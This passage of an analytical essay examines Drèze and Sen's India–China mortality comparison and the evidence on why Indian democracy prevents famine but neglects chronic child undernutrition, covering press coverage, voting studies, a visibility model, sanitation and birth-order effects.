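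Drèze and Sen also blame mass illiteracy, which made it harder for poor Indians to turn their deprivation into a political issue. This is close to Sen's 1982 complaint about the elite, although by 1989 he and Drèze gave more weight to what makes news. Better surveys and persistent reporting should help if voters overlook chronic undernutrition because it is hard to see, but publicity will achieve less if influential people know about it and do not much mind. Drèze and Sen leave room for both explanations. They thought Indian politicians and journalists had largely failed to make regular hunger a major issue, but saw some signs of change.

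### The eight-year calculation

Drèze and Sen used a short calculation to convey how many people die of ordinary deprivation. In 1986 India had 781 million people and a death rate of 12 per 1,000. China's rate was 7 per 1,000. They asked how many fewer Indians would die each year at the Chinese rate:

(12 − 7) ÷ 1,000 × 781 million = 3.9 million

They then compared this with the highest estimate of the famine's toll:

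29.5 million ÷ 3.9 million = 7.6 years

About every eight years, India's higher death rate in normal times led to more deaths than the Chinese famine had. Drèze and Sen described these deaths as skeletons in India's cupboard. With Peng's estimate of 23 million famine deaths, the interval is about six years.

Sen had published an earlier version of the comparison in *Hunger and Entitlements* (1987). He used India's population from the 1981 census, which gave 3.3 million extra deaths a year and a period of just under nine years. He was also more explicit about the cause, attributing the extra deaths to a lack of health services and medical attention as well as a lack of food.

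### Testing the calculation

The estimate of India's extra deaths is sensitive to small changes in the death rates. Judith Banister, a demographer who corrected Chinese statistics for missing deaths, put China's rate at 8.0 per 1,000 in 1984. Using 8 instead of 7 for China lowers the estimate from 3.9 million a year to 3.1 million. If India's figures missed deaths too, the gap would widen again.

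The choice of China as the standard matters even more, because few countries that poor had such a low death rate. The table below gives the number of years that India's extra deaths would take to equal the famine's toll. Its last column replaces China with a hypothetical country whose death rate is 10 per 1,000, lower than India's but not exceptionally low.

| Estimate of famine deaths | China's death rate at 7 (Drèze and Sen) | China's death rate at 8 (Banister) | Invented country's rate of 10 |
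|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5 million | 4.2 years | 5.3 years | 10.6 years |
| 23 million | 5.9 years | 7.4 years | 14.7 years |
| 29.5 million | 7.6 years | 9.4 years | 18.9 years |

Comparing India with China is reasonable for estimating how many deaths a poor country could have avoided, since China had shown what was possible. But the calculation divides China's famine toll by India's excess deaths, and the two use different baselines. The famine toll is measured against China's own recent past, while the Indian figure is measured against China's lower death rate. Measured against its own past, India had no excess deaths in 1986, because its death rate had been falling for decades.

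India also had more people in 1986 than China had during the famine, when China's population was about 660 million. The highest estimate of famine deaths therefore amounts to 45 for every 1,000 people. At 5 extra deaths per 1,000 a year, India would reach that level in nine years, only a little longer than the original answer. Multiplying 3.9 million by the number of years since independence would be a bigger mistake, because the gap between the two countries opened gradually, as Chinese health improved faster. Sen notes that their life expectancies were similar in the early 1950s.

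A more basic weakness is that these are crude death rates, meaning deaths per 1,000 people of all ages. A country with many old people can have a high crude rate even if people of every age are healthier than elsewhere. Drèze and Sen recognise this problem when they discuss changes within China, but their eight-year calculation does not adjust for it. It is unclear which country this favours in the 1980s, because India's higher birth rate gave it a larger share of infants, who die at high rates in poor countries, while China had a larger share of old people.

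Life expectancy at birth avoids the problem because it does not depend on a country's age structure. Estimates for 1981 were between 65 and 68 years for China and in the low to mid 50s for India. This gap of ten years or more confirms that India was doing much worse, although it does not give a number of deaths.

Comparing crude death rates would now give the opposite result, because China's population has aged. In 2023 its death rate was nearly 8 per 1,000, while India's was between 6 and 7. But young children are still much more likely to die in India. United Nations estimates for 2023 put deaths before the age of five at about 28 per 1,000 births in India and 6 in China. With roughly 23 million births a year, India loses about half a million more young children annually than it would at the Chinese rate. This excess is far smaller than the one Drèze and Sen calculated for the whole population,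 and at this rate it would take 33 years to match the lowest estimate of the famine's toll and 58 years to match the highest.

The figure of 3.9 million is not a count of deaths from hunger. A child who dies of diarrhoea in a village without a clinic may be undernourished, but clean water or treatment might have saved the child on the same diet. Differences in medical care, sanitation and schooling must explain some of the gap between the two countries, but the calculation does not show how much.

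### How China pulled ahead before 1979

Life expectancy in China rose from the low 40s around the middle of the century to the mid or high 60s by the late 1970s. Economic growth looks like the obvious cause, because the World Bank reported in 1988 that income per head had grown by 5.1 per cent a year in China since 1965, compared with 1.8 per cent in India.

Drèze and Sen work backwards from the Bank's own estimates for 1986, $300 per head in China and $290 in India, to show that the reported growth rates cannot be right. At those rates, China would have had about $106 per head in 1965 and India about $200, in 1986 prices. China would then have been about half as rich as India, and poorer than Ethiopia, the poorest country in the Bank's tables, was in 1986. But the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that China's output per head in 1958 was about 20 per cent higher than India's. Drèze and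 Sen conclude that China did not grow much faster than India before its market reforms of 1979, by which time most of China's improvement in health had happened.

China's grain output per person barely rose, from 301 kg in 1955–57 to 305 kg in 1975–77. Drèze and Sen argue that the main change was in what the state provided. Communes ran clinics and cooperative medical insurance, and "barefoot doctors", villagers with basic medical training, treated people who had never had access to a physician. In 1981 China had one doctor for every 1,730 people, and India one for every 3,700. Indian doctors usually had more demanding training, but Chinese medical staff were spread more evenly between town and country. Food rationing also covered rural China, except during the chaos of the famine, whereas in most of India it served mainly the towns. They call this route "support-led security", in which a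 government provides food, health care and education widely without waiting for the country to become rich.

The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The timing rules out fast growth and a large rise in grain output as the main causes. The timing does not show how much each service contributed, or how much of the gain came from more equal access to food and how much from better control of infection.

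India's public provision remained weaker than China's long after its economy began to grow quickly. A New Statesman review of *An Uncertain Glory*, a later book by Drèze and Sen, put government health spending at 2.7 per cent of national income in China and 1.2 per cent in India. In *Quality of Life*, Sen (2011) called it "rather silly" to obsess over whether India's growth rate would overtake China's without comparing the two countries in other respects.

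### The limits of political commitment

Drèze and Sen trace China's public services to a leadership determined to improve the lives of the poor, and connect this determination with Communist ideology. They admit that "political will" is a vague idea that people often use to fill gaps in an explanation. Their account risks being circular, because much of the evidence that China's leaders were committed is that they built the services. The leaders' confidence in their own plans had also helped to cause the famine.

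Events after 1979 showed how easily the government could cut back these services. The reforms returned farming to individual families and were an economic success. Farm output doubled between 1979 and 1986, and the number of rural people below the official poverty line fell from 200 million to 70 million. But the communes had paid for much of the rural health system. In 1977 about 90 per cent of production brigades, the units within communes, offered cooperative medical insurance. By 1985 only about 34 per cent did.

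Health stopped improving during the same period. Banister estimated that life expectancy slipped from 65.1 years in 1978 to 64.6 in 1984, and that infant deaths rose from 37 to 50 per 1,000 births. All of that rise was among girls, whose death rate went from 38 to 67 per 1,000, while the rate for boys fell from 37 to 34. Drèze and Sen suspect that China's 1979 limits on family size led some parents who wanted a son to neglect or kill their daughters. They warn that the estimates are speculative, and better recording of deaths may explain part of the apparent rise in China's overall death rate. The government changed its policies on rural health care and family size with remarkably little public discussion.

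Sen had already rejected the idea that poor countries must choose between political liberty and better health. He argued in The New York Review of Books that giving up liberty does not guarantee food, because a government that nobody can vote out is unpredictable. Evidence from several places supports him. Costa Rica, Jamaica and Sri Lanka all built extensive public services while holding competitive elections, and the Indian state of Kerala achieved health results comparable with China's under the same national constitution as Bihar.

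## Why news coverage and voters respond to sudden crises

Drèze and Sen's explanation of the Indian record has several steps. Reporters must think hunger is worth a story, voters must hear about it and hold the government responsible, and ministers must expect this and act in time. Famine can trigger every step while chronic undernutrition fails to trigger one or more of them. Each step depends on visibility, meaning how easily voters can observe an outcome and attribute it to the government. Drèze and Sen argued mainly from the history of India and China. Other economists have measured several of the steps, mostly by studying what happens after droughts, storms and earthquakes.

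### How hunger becomes news

In his lecture to economists in New Delhi, Sen said an active press was perhaps the best early warning system a country can have. He thought Indian opposition parties tended to take up a threatened famine after newspapers had reported it, so political pressure depended on journalism. For detailed evidence he referred to the journalist Narasimhan Ram, who studied how the Indian press responded to hunger. Ram later wrote the chapter on the press in *The Political Economy of Hunger*, which Drèze and Sen edited for UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute.

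The effect of news on disaster relief is hard to measure because the worst disasters attract reporters, and many would attract aid even if nobody reported them. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), addressed this by using the chance timing of other news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government gave its victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid.

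Eisensee and Strömberg applied the same reasoning to 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of them, and the US government sent relief to 19 per cent. For each disaster, the economists recorded whether the Olympic Games were on and how crowded the news was over the next 40 days, measured by the minutes broadcasts gave to their top three items. Neither measure was correlated with the number of people killed or affected, so any link between these measures and relief probably came through the news.

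Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. For borderline newsworthy disasters, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 points, although the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be as small as 20. For the average disaster, the effect was probably no more than 16 points, because a huge earthquake gets relief even without coverage and many small landslides get none even with it. If Indian politics works similarly, press coverage matters most in doubtful cases, such as a cluster of starvation deaths in one district.

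Coverage depended much more on the type of disaster. The last column of the table shows how many people each type of disaster would have to kill to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, if both happened in the same country and year and affected the same number of people.

| Type of disaster | Number in the sample | Share on US network news | Deaths needed to match one in an eruption |
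|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption | 102 | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 |

The ratio for food shortages is striking but unreliable, because the sample includes only 38 food shortages and the networks covered 3 per cent of them, or about one. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that a change of one standard error would make the ratio about five times larger or smaller. The ratio for droughts is more reliable because the networks covered about 13 of 326.

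Eisensee and Strömberg find that famine is one of the least newsworthy natural disasters, and they contrast this with Sen's view that the drama of famine attracts coverage. The two claims can both be true, because Sen compared famine with ordinary hunger, while Eisensee and Strömberg compared it with eruptions and earthquakes. Andrew Natsios, who later ran the US government's aid agency, noted in 1995 that famines offer reporters fewer spectacular events than earthquakes do. The finding and Natsios's observation make it less safe to assume that the press will notice a famine early.

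Chronic undernutrition presumably ranks lower still, but the study cannot confirm this because undernutrition has no starting date. Eisensee and Strömberg searched for coverage from two days before each disaster to forty days after it, and they dropped 408 disasters for which they knew only the year.

Their results suggest indirectly that chronic undernutrition will get little coverage, because it harms far more people than it kills. When ten times as many people died in a disaster, the chance of coverage rose by about 10 percentage points. When ten times as many were affected, it rose by only about 3 points. The chance that the relief agency responded rose by about 10 points in both cases. In the invented district, chronic undernutrition leaves 27,000 living children stunted but accounts for only five or six deaths a day.

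Coverage also depended on who the victims were. Among disasters of the same type and size, one in Asia needed 43 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of appearing on American television, and one in Africa needed 45 times as many. Indian newspapers are much closer to Indian hunger, but few readers of the English-language dailies lived like the landless labourers of Bihar. An editor may leave out a story about hungry labourers because nobody has noticed them, or because readers have little interest in them. Better statistics would help much more in the first case than in the second.

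Fetzer and Garg (2025) found similar patterns in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage rose after disasters, mainly earthquakes, accidents and wildfires. Droughts, floods and extreme temperatures received less coverage. Coverage was also strongly related to the number of deaths.

### How voters judge a bad monsoon

Indian voters punish governments for bad weather. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) compares the results of 21,532 state legislature contests in 28 Indian states between 1977 and 1999 with each district's rainfall during the previous monsoon, from June to September.

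Harvests were best when rainfall was about one standard deviation above the district's own average. Each standard deviation away from that level, in either direction, reduced the value of the crop by about 5.4 per cent and the vote share of the state's ruling coalition by about 3.25 percentage points. The winning margin was 5.26 points or less in a quarter of the contests, so the weather could easily decide who won. As a check, Cole and colleagues compared each monsoon with the election before it and found no relationship, as one would expect if the rain caused the change in votes.

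Voters directed their anger at the state government. For each standard deviation of bad rain, incumbent local representatives lost about 2.2 points if they belonged to the ruling coalition and gained about 2 points if they belonged to the opposition.

Cole and colleagues explain why it can be rational for voters to blame ministers after a drought, even though ministers do not control the monsoon. A farmer whose income has fallen may not know how much of the loss came from the rain and how much from poor government, so it makes sense to think somewhat less of the ministers in charge. If good governments can soften the effects of a drought, voters can also learn from it which governments are good. Jagdish Shettigar, a leader of the Bharatiya Janata Party, said in 2003 that a bad monsoon would not by itself decide an election, but the way a government managed it would. He thought the party had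 lost Delhi in 1998 because voters believed it had handled an onion shortage badly.

The study gives Shettigar limited support. State governments did spend more on relief after bad rains, and voters rewarded those that spent more. But the average increase in relief won back only about one-seventh of the votes lost because of the weather, or a little under half a point of a 3.25-point loss. Voters rewarded only relief given in the season before an election, and governments spent more on crisis relief in election years.

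Elections therefore gave Indian governments a fairly weak reason to help after a drought, which was strongest near the end of their term. Bihar in early 1967 did not fit this pattern, because ministers avoided declaring a famine even though an election was weeks away. They may have felt sure of winning, since Congress had governed Bihar since independence. Cole and colleagues begin their study in 1977 because Congress could no longer be sure of winning after that date.

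Voters' short memories are an even greater obstacle to reducing chronic undernutrition. If a new government starts feeding pregnant women in its first year, the children will be about three at the next election and will not finish school for more than a decade. Their parents may never learn that the children would otherwise have been shorter. A family that receives relief wages, by contrast, notices the benefit within days.

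### Relief and preparation

American voters have also rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* by comparing records of natural disasters and government spending with election results. Voters' behaviour gave the government a reason to prepare too little, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in future damage. Voters probably overlook preparation because they have trouble giving credit for preventing damage they never saw.

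This supports the visibility explanation of chronic undernutrition, because clean water and vaccination also prevent illness that nobody then observes. But it is a problem for Drèze and Sen's account of famine. They argue that political pressure gives Indian officials a reason to stay ready between droughts, but voters like those in the American study would give them no credit for doing so.

Part of the answer may be that much of India's famine prevention is relief. Officials offer work and grain after a harvest has failed, to people who know they need help. India made slower progress in protecting farmers from drought, and most of its cropped land still lacked irrigation in the 1980s. The American result would lead one to expect this pattern. But irrigation is expensive, and some land is far from any source of water, so votes may have had little to do with the slow progress.

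People may know that a public programme has helped them and still not vote on that basis. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues, in *How do voters respond to welfare vis-à-vis public good programs?*, used a survey in which rural households in West Bengal reported benefiting both from local public goods, which serve everyone, and from welfare payments and similar help, which officials can give to one family and refuse to another. Only the welfare benefits won votes. When new constituency boundaries changed the level of political competition in some villages, higher levels of government shifted only the welfare benefits between local councils.

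Rations are the kind of programme that won votes in West Bengal, unlike drains and clean water, which can also help a child to grow. Bardhan and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of clientelism, in which politicians exchange benefits for political support. The result also suggests that making a public service more noticeable may not be enough to win votes.

### How governments respond to informed voters

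In a passage that Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, Sen argued that a democratic government facing elections and a free press "cannot help but make such an effort" to prevent famine. The evidence from Indian states supports the weaker claim that some democratic governments try harder than others.

According to Cole and colleagues, the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found that Indian state governments increased food distribution and disaster relief more after bad weather or harvests if their voters were more literate and read more newspapers. In their model, as summarised by The Communication Initiative, politicians work harder when voters can observe their effort, because they want to distinguish themselves from lazy rivals. This is good evidence that informed voters affect government spending, but it does not show whether the spending improved children's nutrition.

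The political pressure that makes governments act can also lead them to send relief to the wrong places. Tarquinio (2020) found that governments in three Indian states allocated drought relief partly by official measures of need and partly for political reasons. Areas that received relief had higher farm production, but some of the money appears to have gone where it was less useful.

### Mani and Mukand's model

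In *Democracy, visibility and public good provision*, Mani and Mukand (2007) built a mathematical model to explain why a government might do one job well and neglect another. Their main example is famine prevention and malnutrition, which they argue should be studied together because effort spent on one may come at the expense of the other.

An outcome may have low visibility for two reasons. It may be hard to observe, as deaths from malnutrition are. Drèze and Sen compared those deaths to "three hundred Jumbo Jet crashes a day", with children making up more than half of the victims. An outcome may also be easy to observe but hard to attribute. A state's literacy rate is easy to measure, for example, but it depends on parents and teachers as well as the government. Chronic undernutrition has both problems, since stunting is easy to miss and has many causes besides government policy.

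In the model, a government provides two services, and its result in each is the sum of three things:

result = competence + effort + luck

Competence is the government's general ability, which is the same in both services. Effort includes money and staff. Luck is everything outside the government's control, and it varies more for the less visible service. Voters see the results but not how the government divided its budget. Nobody, including the ministers, knows exactly how competent the government is. Ministers want to stay in office with as little effort as possible.

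In the model, the probability of an election at the end of the first term represents how democratic the country is. Whoever governs in the second term makes no effort, because there is no further election to win. Voters therefore want the most competent government they can get. They re-elect the current government if its apparent competence, relative to an average challenger's, makes up for any advantage the challenger has in charm.

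To judge competence, voters subtract from each result the effort they expected the government to make. They then combine what is left with their earlier opinion, giving more weight to the less noisy result:

weight on a service = (1 ÷ its noise variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + the sum of 1 ÷ noise variance for both services)

The noise variance measures how much luck affects a result, and the prior variance measures how unsure voters initially were about the government. The government puts more effort into the service with the larger weight because each unit of effort there improves its reputation more.

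Voters know that the government favours the more visible service, and they allow for this when they judge the result. But if the government put less effort into that service, it would fall short of what voters expected and look incompetent, so it has to continue doing so.

A planner who cared about voters would divide effort according to how much they valued each service. In the political version, voters' preferences don't affect the government's choice, and it would work harder on the more visible service even if voters got almost no benefit from it. Few real politicians ignore what people want so completely, but Mani and Mukand note that a government that also cared about public services would still favor the more visible one.

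### An invented example

This illustration uses invented numbers, not estimates by Mani and Mukand. Voters' prior variance is 1. The noise variance is 0.25 for famine prevention and 4 for nutrition, because voters can learn a lot about a government from mass starvation and very little from children's heights. Dividing 1 by each variance gives 1, 4 and 0.25, which add up to 5.25.

Weight on famine prevention = 4 ÷ 5.25 = 0.76

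Weight on nutrition = 0.25 ÷ 5.25 = 0.05

The remaining 0.19 is the weight on voters' earlier opinion. They raise their estimate of the government's competence by 0.76 units if famine prevention goes one unit better than they expected, and by 0.05 units if nutrition does.

Suppose the cost of effort on each service is half the square of that effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The government then divides its effort in proportion to the weights, putting 16 units into famine prevention for every unit it puts into nutrition. If voters valued the two services equally, a planner would divide effort equally between them.

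This calculation assumes that work on one service does not make the other more expensive, but both may need the same district officers. Suppose that a unit of famine prevention work raises the cost of further nutrition work by a twentieth as much as a unit of nutrition work does, and vice versa. The ratio of famine prevention work to nutrition work then rises from 16 to 1 to about 80 to 1. If the fraction is a sixteenth or more, the government does no nutrition work.

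Better surveys would help, but how much depends on why nutrition is noisy. If the whole variance of 4 came from poor measurement and a new survey reduced it to 1, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. But if only 1 of the 4 came from measurement and the other 3 from incomes, infections and other things the government does not control, even a perfect survey would leave a ratio of 12 to 1, because voters would know how many children were stunted but not whom to blame.

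### Whether more democracy helps

In the model, more democracy makes the government work harder overall but can also widen the gap between the two services. If an election is certain and the value of holding office makes effort on each service ten times its weight, the government puts 7.6 units of effort into famine prevention and 0.5 into nutrition. If the chance of an election is only half, it puts in 3.8 and 0.2. Nutrition gets more effort in the more democratic country, but the gap roughly doubles, from 3.6 to 7.1 units.

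Mani and Mukand prove that the gap widens in this way if the services compete for the same resources and the cost of effort does not rise too steeply. In an extension of their model, the gap grows up to an intermediate level of democracy and then shrinks. They consider this consistent with the fact that very democratic countries do not neglect health and education.

In the extension, two equally democratic countries can also end up with very different services, because effort multiplies competence instead of adding to it. Even a competent government shows voters little of its ability if it spends almost nothing on nutrition. Voters who expect neglect therefore learn little from the results, and ministers have little reason to improve them. If voters expect a serious effort, they learn more from the results, and the government has more to gain from trying. Mani and Mukand suggest that political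 activism and media campaigns could help change what voters expect. Differences in expectations might help explain why Sri Lanka, which had a similar level of democracy to India, did much better on infant mortality and literacy.

It is unclear whether India is an intermediate democracy. It has held regular elections since the early 1950s, so it should rank near the top if democracy means only the probability of an election. Mani and Mukand intend that probability to represent, more broadly, how much a government's survival depends on what people think of its competence. On that definition, India could be in the middle if many votes depend on caste or local favours. But without a separate way to measure that dependence, one could explain almost any record by choosing a suitable level of democracy.

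The model also depends on famine prevention being a clear test of competence. Bihar gives some reason to doubt this, because critics and the government could not agree on how many people had starved, and historians still disagree about the death toll. Cole and colleagues' results also suggest that voters cannot easily separate a government's performance from the weather. A famine as large as Bengal's would leave much less room for argument, so the model fits very large disasters better than moderate ones.

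Mani and Mukand cite an estimate by Stephen Devereux that fewer than 100,000 of the twentieth century's 70 million famine deaths occurred in democracies. If the drought in Bihar killed 200,000 people, the estimate is much too low, but democracies would still account for well under 1 per cent of the total.

### Testing the explanation on chronic undernutrition

Most of this evidence concerns sudden events, and some of the methods exclude chronic undernutrition. Cole and colleagues compare each district's rainfall with its own average and allow for permanent differences between districts. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a bad monsoon, but it also subtracts each district's normal level of hunger, much as excess mortality subtracts the deaths of an ordinary year. If governments lost votes everywhere because of chronic hunger, this method would not detect it.

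The closest evidence in Mani and Mukand's paper concerns vaccination, which, like good nutrition, prevents illness in ways people rarely notice. They cite Varun Gauri and Peyvand Khaleghian (2002), who found that democracies vaccinated a smaller share of people than autocracies did. Democracies also spent proportionally more on treating illness, whose benefits patients can see. These findings fit the theory, but democracies and autocracies differ in many other ways, and vaccination is much simpler to provide than good nutrition.

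In *Democracy & the Right to Food*, Drèze tried to make chronic undernutrition harder to overlook. He cited the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99, in which 47 per cent of children were undernourished, 52 per cent of adult women were anaemic and 36 per cent of women were dangerously thin. He called this a "nutrition emergency", although people normally use "emergency" for something sudden. The word makes sense if the main problem is that politicians and journalists do not notice hunger that never changes quickly.

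A direct test of whether poor visibility slows India's progress against stunting would compare similar districts after a survey began publishing stunting rates for only some of them. If politicians in the districts with published rates spent more on child health, or lost votes when the rates were bad, poor visibility would be part of the reason. If nothing changed, it would be more likely that influential people did not care enough or that their governments did not know how to reduce stunting.

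## Other explanations, and the Indian states that did better

Poor visibility is only one possible reason for India's slow progress against chronic undernutrition. The task may be much harder than preventing famine. Parties may win more votes with jobs and cheap grain than with clinics, even when voters know that the clinics are empty. No food programme can address some causes of stunting, and one economist argues that the growth standards exaggerate the problem. The southern states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu have far less stunting than India as a whole, and they offer a test because they share its constitution and national newspapers.

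### Protecting incomes and raising them

Drèze and Sen call famine relief "entitlement protection" and the reduction of chronic hunger "entitlement promotion". Protection can stop when the harvest recovers, but promotion has to continue in ordinary years and reach many times as many people.

By a rough calculation, drought relief in the invented district of one million people costs less over time than a feeding programme for young children. Suppose that after a drought 50,000 people work on relief sites for 300 days, earning 15 million days' wages. Giving all 90,000 children under five one small meal on 300 days a year takes 27 million meals. If a day's wage costs as much as five of these meals, the relief costs as much as 75 million meals, and the feeding programme costs more than that by the end of its third year. If such a drought comes once every 15 years, the feeding programme costs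 more than five times as much as the relief over that period, and it does not provide clean water or nurses.

Famine relief is also easier to direct to the right people. The labour test identifies hungry workers, but health workers have to measure every child to find the stunted ones. They have to do it early, because most of the height deficit usually develops before a child's second birthday.

But cost alone cannot explain India's record. Drèze and Sen point out that basic health care and primary teaching depend mostly on labour and that wages are low in a poor country, so a poor government has less money than a rich one but also needs less to provide these services. They cite Jamaica, where average real income fell by about a quarter between 1973 and 1980 while an elected government expanded health care, food subsidies and public employment. Infant mortality fell by about half during the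 1970s, and the share of rural children under five who were undernourished fell from 12.1 to 8.3 per cent between 1970 and 1978. Drèze and Sen treat these figures cautiously because Jamaica's statistics are weak, but they suggest that a poor democracy can improve children's health even when its economy is shrinking.

In India, preventing famine and reducing chronic undernutrition have also come to rely on some of the same programmes. An article about the drought of the mid-2010s on South Asia Citizens Wire, an online archive, argued that the simplest way to prevent starvation was now to expand permanent programmes by offering more work under the rural jobs scheme, issuing extra rations and improving school meals. A government that runs such programmes every year has less to organise when the rains fail. However, the article found no sign that the government was expanding them.

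### Promises that win votes

Varshney (2002), in *Poverty Eradication and Democracy in the Developing World*, cites a finding by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues that nearly all of the world's economic miracles and disasters have happened under dictatorships. Poor democracies have tended to avoid catastrophe without reducing poverty quickly. Drèze and Sen found a similar pattern when they compared India with China.

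Varshney argues that politicians in poor democracies prefer direct remedies for poverty, such as subsidised loans, grants of land and public jobs, to indirect ones, chiefly policies that speed up economic growth. Direct remedies win votes because a family knows at once that it has received a loan, and from whom. Growth may do more for the same family over twenty years, but few voters connect a better wage with a change in trade policy made years earlier. The survey of voters in West Bengal is consistent with this explanation.

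He also argues that poor people seldom vote as a class. Parties find it easier to organise them by caste, religion or language, and a party with a low-caste following may put dignity and a share of government posts ahead of child health. Its supporters may want that after generations of humiliation. But where caste and poverty largely coincide, a party that works for its own group also works for most of the poor.

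In *Democracy, Public Expenditures, and the Poor*, Keefer and Khemani (2005) think that many Indian voters want better services but do not believe anyone who promises them. They imagine a village of 30 families choosing between a government job for one resident and a teacher who will make one child in each family literate. If literacy raises a person's lifetime income by 30 per cent, the teacher is worth nine average lifetime incomes to the village (30 × 0.3). The job would have to pay about ten times the average wage to match that. The village might still prefer the job, because its residents have seen candidates give jobs to supporters but rarely seen one make a teacher turn up. They have reason to doubt such promises, since investigators who visited village schools in northern India without warning found almost two-thirds of the teachers absent.

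A party could earn trust by providing good services for many years, but brokers and gifts win votes sooner. An article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) describes how parties hand out large amounts of cash at elections and rely on local brokers who help voters obtain public services and benefits. It cites the economists Philip Keefer and Razvan Vlaicu, who suggest that politicians buy votes partly because a reputation for good policy is so hard to build.

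The credibility explanation suggests that publishing stunting rates would help less than the visibility explanation implies. If voters can see that the clinic has no staff but expect every party to leave it that way, more figures will do little until a party convinces them that it would staff the clinic. The weakness of the credibility explanation is that researchers rarely measure what voters believe. Without that evidence, they can end up reasoning in a circle, inferring from poor services that voters distrust politicians and then using that distrust to explain the poor services.

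### Causes that food does not reach

Children's growth improved greatly in Costa Rica without a large increase in food. According to Drèze and Sen, the share of children who were stunted fell from 16.9 per cent in 1966 to 7.6 per cent in 1978. Over the same period, average calorie intake rose slightly in the countryside, from 1,894 to 2,020 a day, and fell in the towns, from 2,330 to 1,947. The main change was the introduction of rural and community health programmes, which the government directed first to the districts where most infants died. Where these programmes eventually covered at least three-quarters of the population, infant deaths fell from 80 per 1,000 births in 1968–69 to 17 in 1979–80. Where they covered less than a tenth, infant deaths fell from 49 to 21. Costa Rica was much richer than India, and Drèze and Sen doubt that poorer countries could improve nutrition so much without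 more food.

Cheap grain alone has sometimes made little difference to children's nutrition in India. The economist Alessandro Tarozzi studied a sudden cut in the rice subsidy in Andhra Pradesh and found no effect on children's weight for their age. Young children may lack other foods more than they lack grain, and a ration of rice or wheat does not provide milk or vegetables. In the national survey of 2019–21, only about 11 per cent of children aged 6 to 23 months had a minimally adequate diet, a measure of how often they eat and how many kinds of food they get.

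Poor sanitation is another possible explanation. In the 2011 census, about half of Indian households had no latrine and defecated in the open. Germs from the faeces cause diarrhoea, and constant exposure to them may also inflame the gut so that children absorb less of what they eat. The economist Dean Spears compared 140 surveys from 65 developing countries in *How Much International Variation in Child Height Can Sanitation Explain?* (2013). He concluded that open defecation could account for much or all of the difference in height between Indian children and African children, who are taller on average although their families are poorer.

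Experiments give this idea mixed support. Spears and Jeffrey Hammer ran a trial in rural Maharashtra and found that a village sanitation campaign made children about 0.3 standard deviations taller. Larger trials in Madhya Pradesh and Odisha found no gain in growth, nor did trials of latrines, clean water and handwashing in Bangladesh, Kenya and Zimbabwe. Spears's defenders can reply that children are exposed to the whole neighbourhood's germs, and that many people in Odisha kept defecating in the open after their families had built latrines. The trials are strong evidence that ordinary latrine programmes do little for height, but they do not show what would happen if open defecation stopped altogether.

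In the Bangladesh trial, children whose families received a food supplement and feeding advice grew about a quarter of a standard deviation taller than others. A typical Indian child is more than one standard deviation below the WHO median height. Even a carefully run nutrition programme would close only a small part of that gap, which strengthens the argument that chronic undernutrition is simply hard to end.

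In *Why Are Indian Children So Short?* (2017), Seema Jayachandran and Rohini Pande compared more than 168,000 children in India and Africa. Firstborn Indian children were no shorter than African firstborns, but later children were, and the gap widened with each birth. Jayachandran and Pande attribute this to a preference for eldest sons. Parents concentrate food and care on the eldest son, and couples who have only daughters keep having children in the hope of a boy, which leaves less money for each child. The pattern was stronger in the Indian regions and religious groups that favour sons most. They estimate that the birth-order pattern explains more than half of the gap in stunting between India and Africa.

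Their critics object that surveys usually measure only children under five, so the sample includes siblings only if they were born close together, and such families may differ from others. Diane Coffey and Spears also found that in India later-born babies are more likely than firstborns to survive the first month, a pattern much weaker in other poor countries. They trace it to the poor nutrition of young mothers, who tend to gain weight and status as they get older. Coffey estimated in 2015 that 42 per cent of Indian women were underweight when they became pregnant, compared with about 17 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Family food rations do little to correct this when young wives eat last.

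These estimates overlap. Spears can account for most or all of the gap with sanitation, and Jayachandran and Pande for more than half of it with birth order, so together they explain well over 100% of it. A family that neglects its youngest daughter may also live in a village without latrines, and it is hard to tell statistically how much height she lost to each cause. The estimates also all compare India with Africa, so they do not explain why Indian politicians did so little about drains or young women's diets.

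### Do the growth standards suit Indian children?

Arvind Panagariya, an economist who later ran the Indian government's policy institute, thinks the figures overstate child undernutrition in India. In *Does India Really Suffer from Worse Child Malnutrition Than Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2013), he disputed the assumption that well-fed children grow alike everywhere. If healthy Indian children are naturally a little shorter, some of them will fall below WHO's cut-off for stunting. Kerala was his strongest example. Infant mortality was several times higher in Senegal than in Kerala, yet Kerala had the higher stunting rate.

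His critics replied that WHO had included well-off children from Delhi among its six national groups. Differences between the groups accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in children's length, while differences between individuals within each group accounted for about 70 per cent. Studies in England also found that young children of Indian descent were roughly as tall as their white neighbours, although their parents were shorter than white parents. Even rich families in India may need more than one generation to reach their full height, because short mothers tend to have small babies. Infant mortality is also a poor indicator of children's growth, because malaria and HIV kill many African children who are not short, and good medical care can keep a short child alive.

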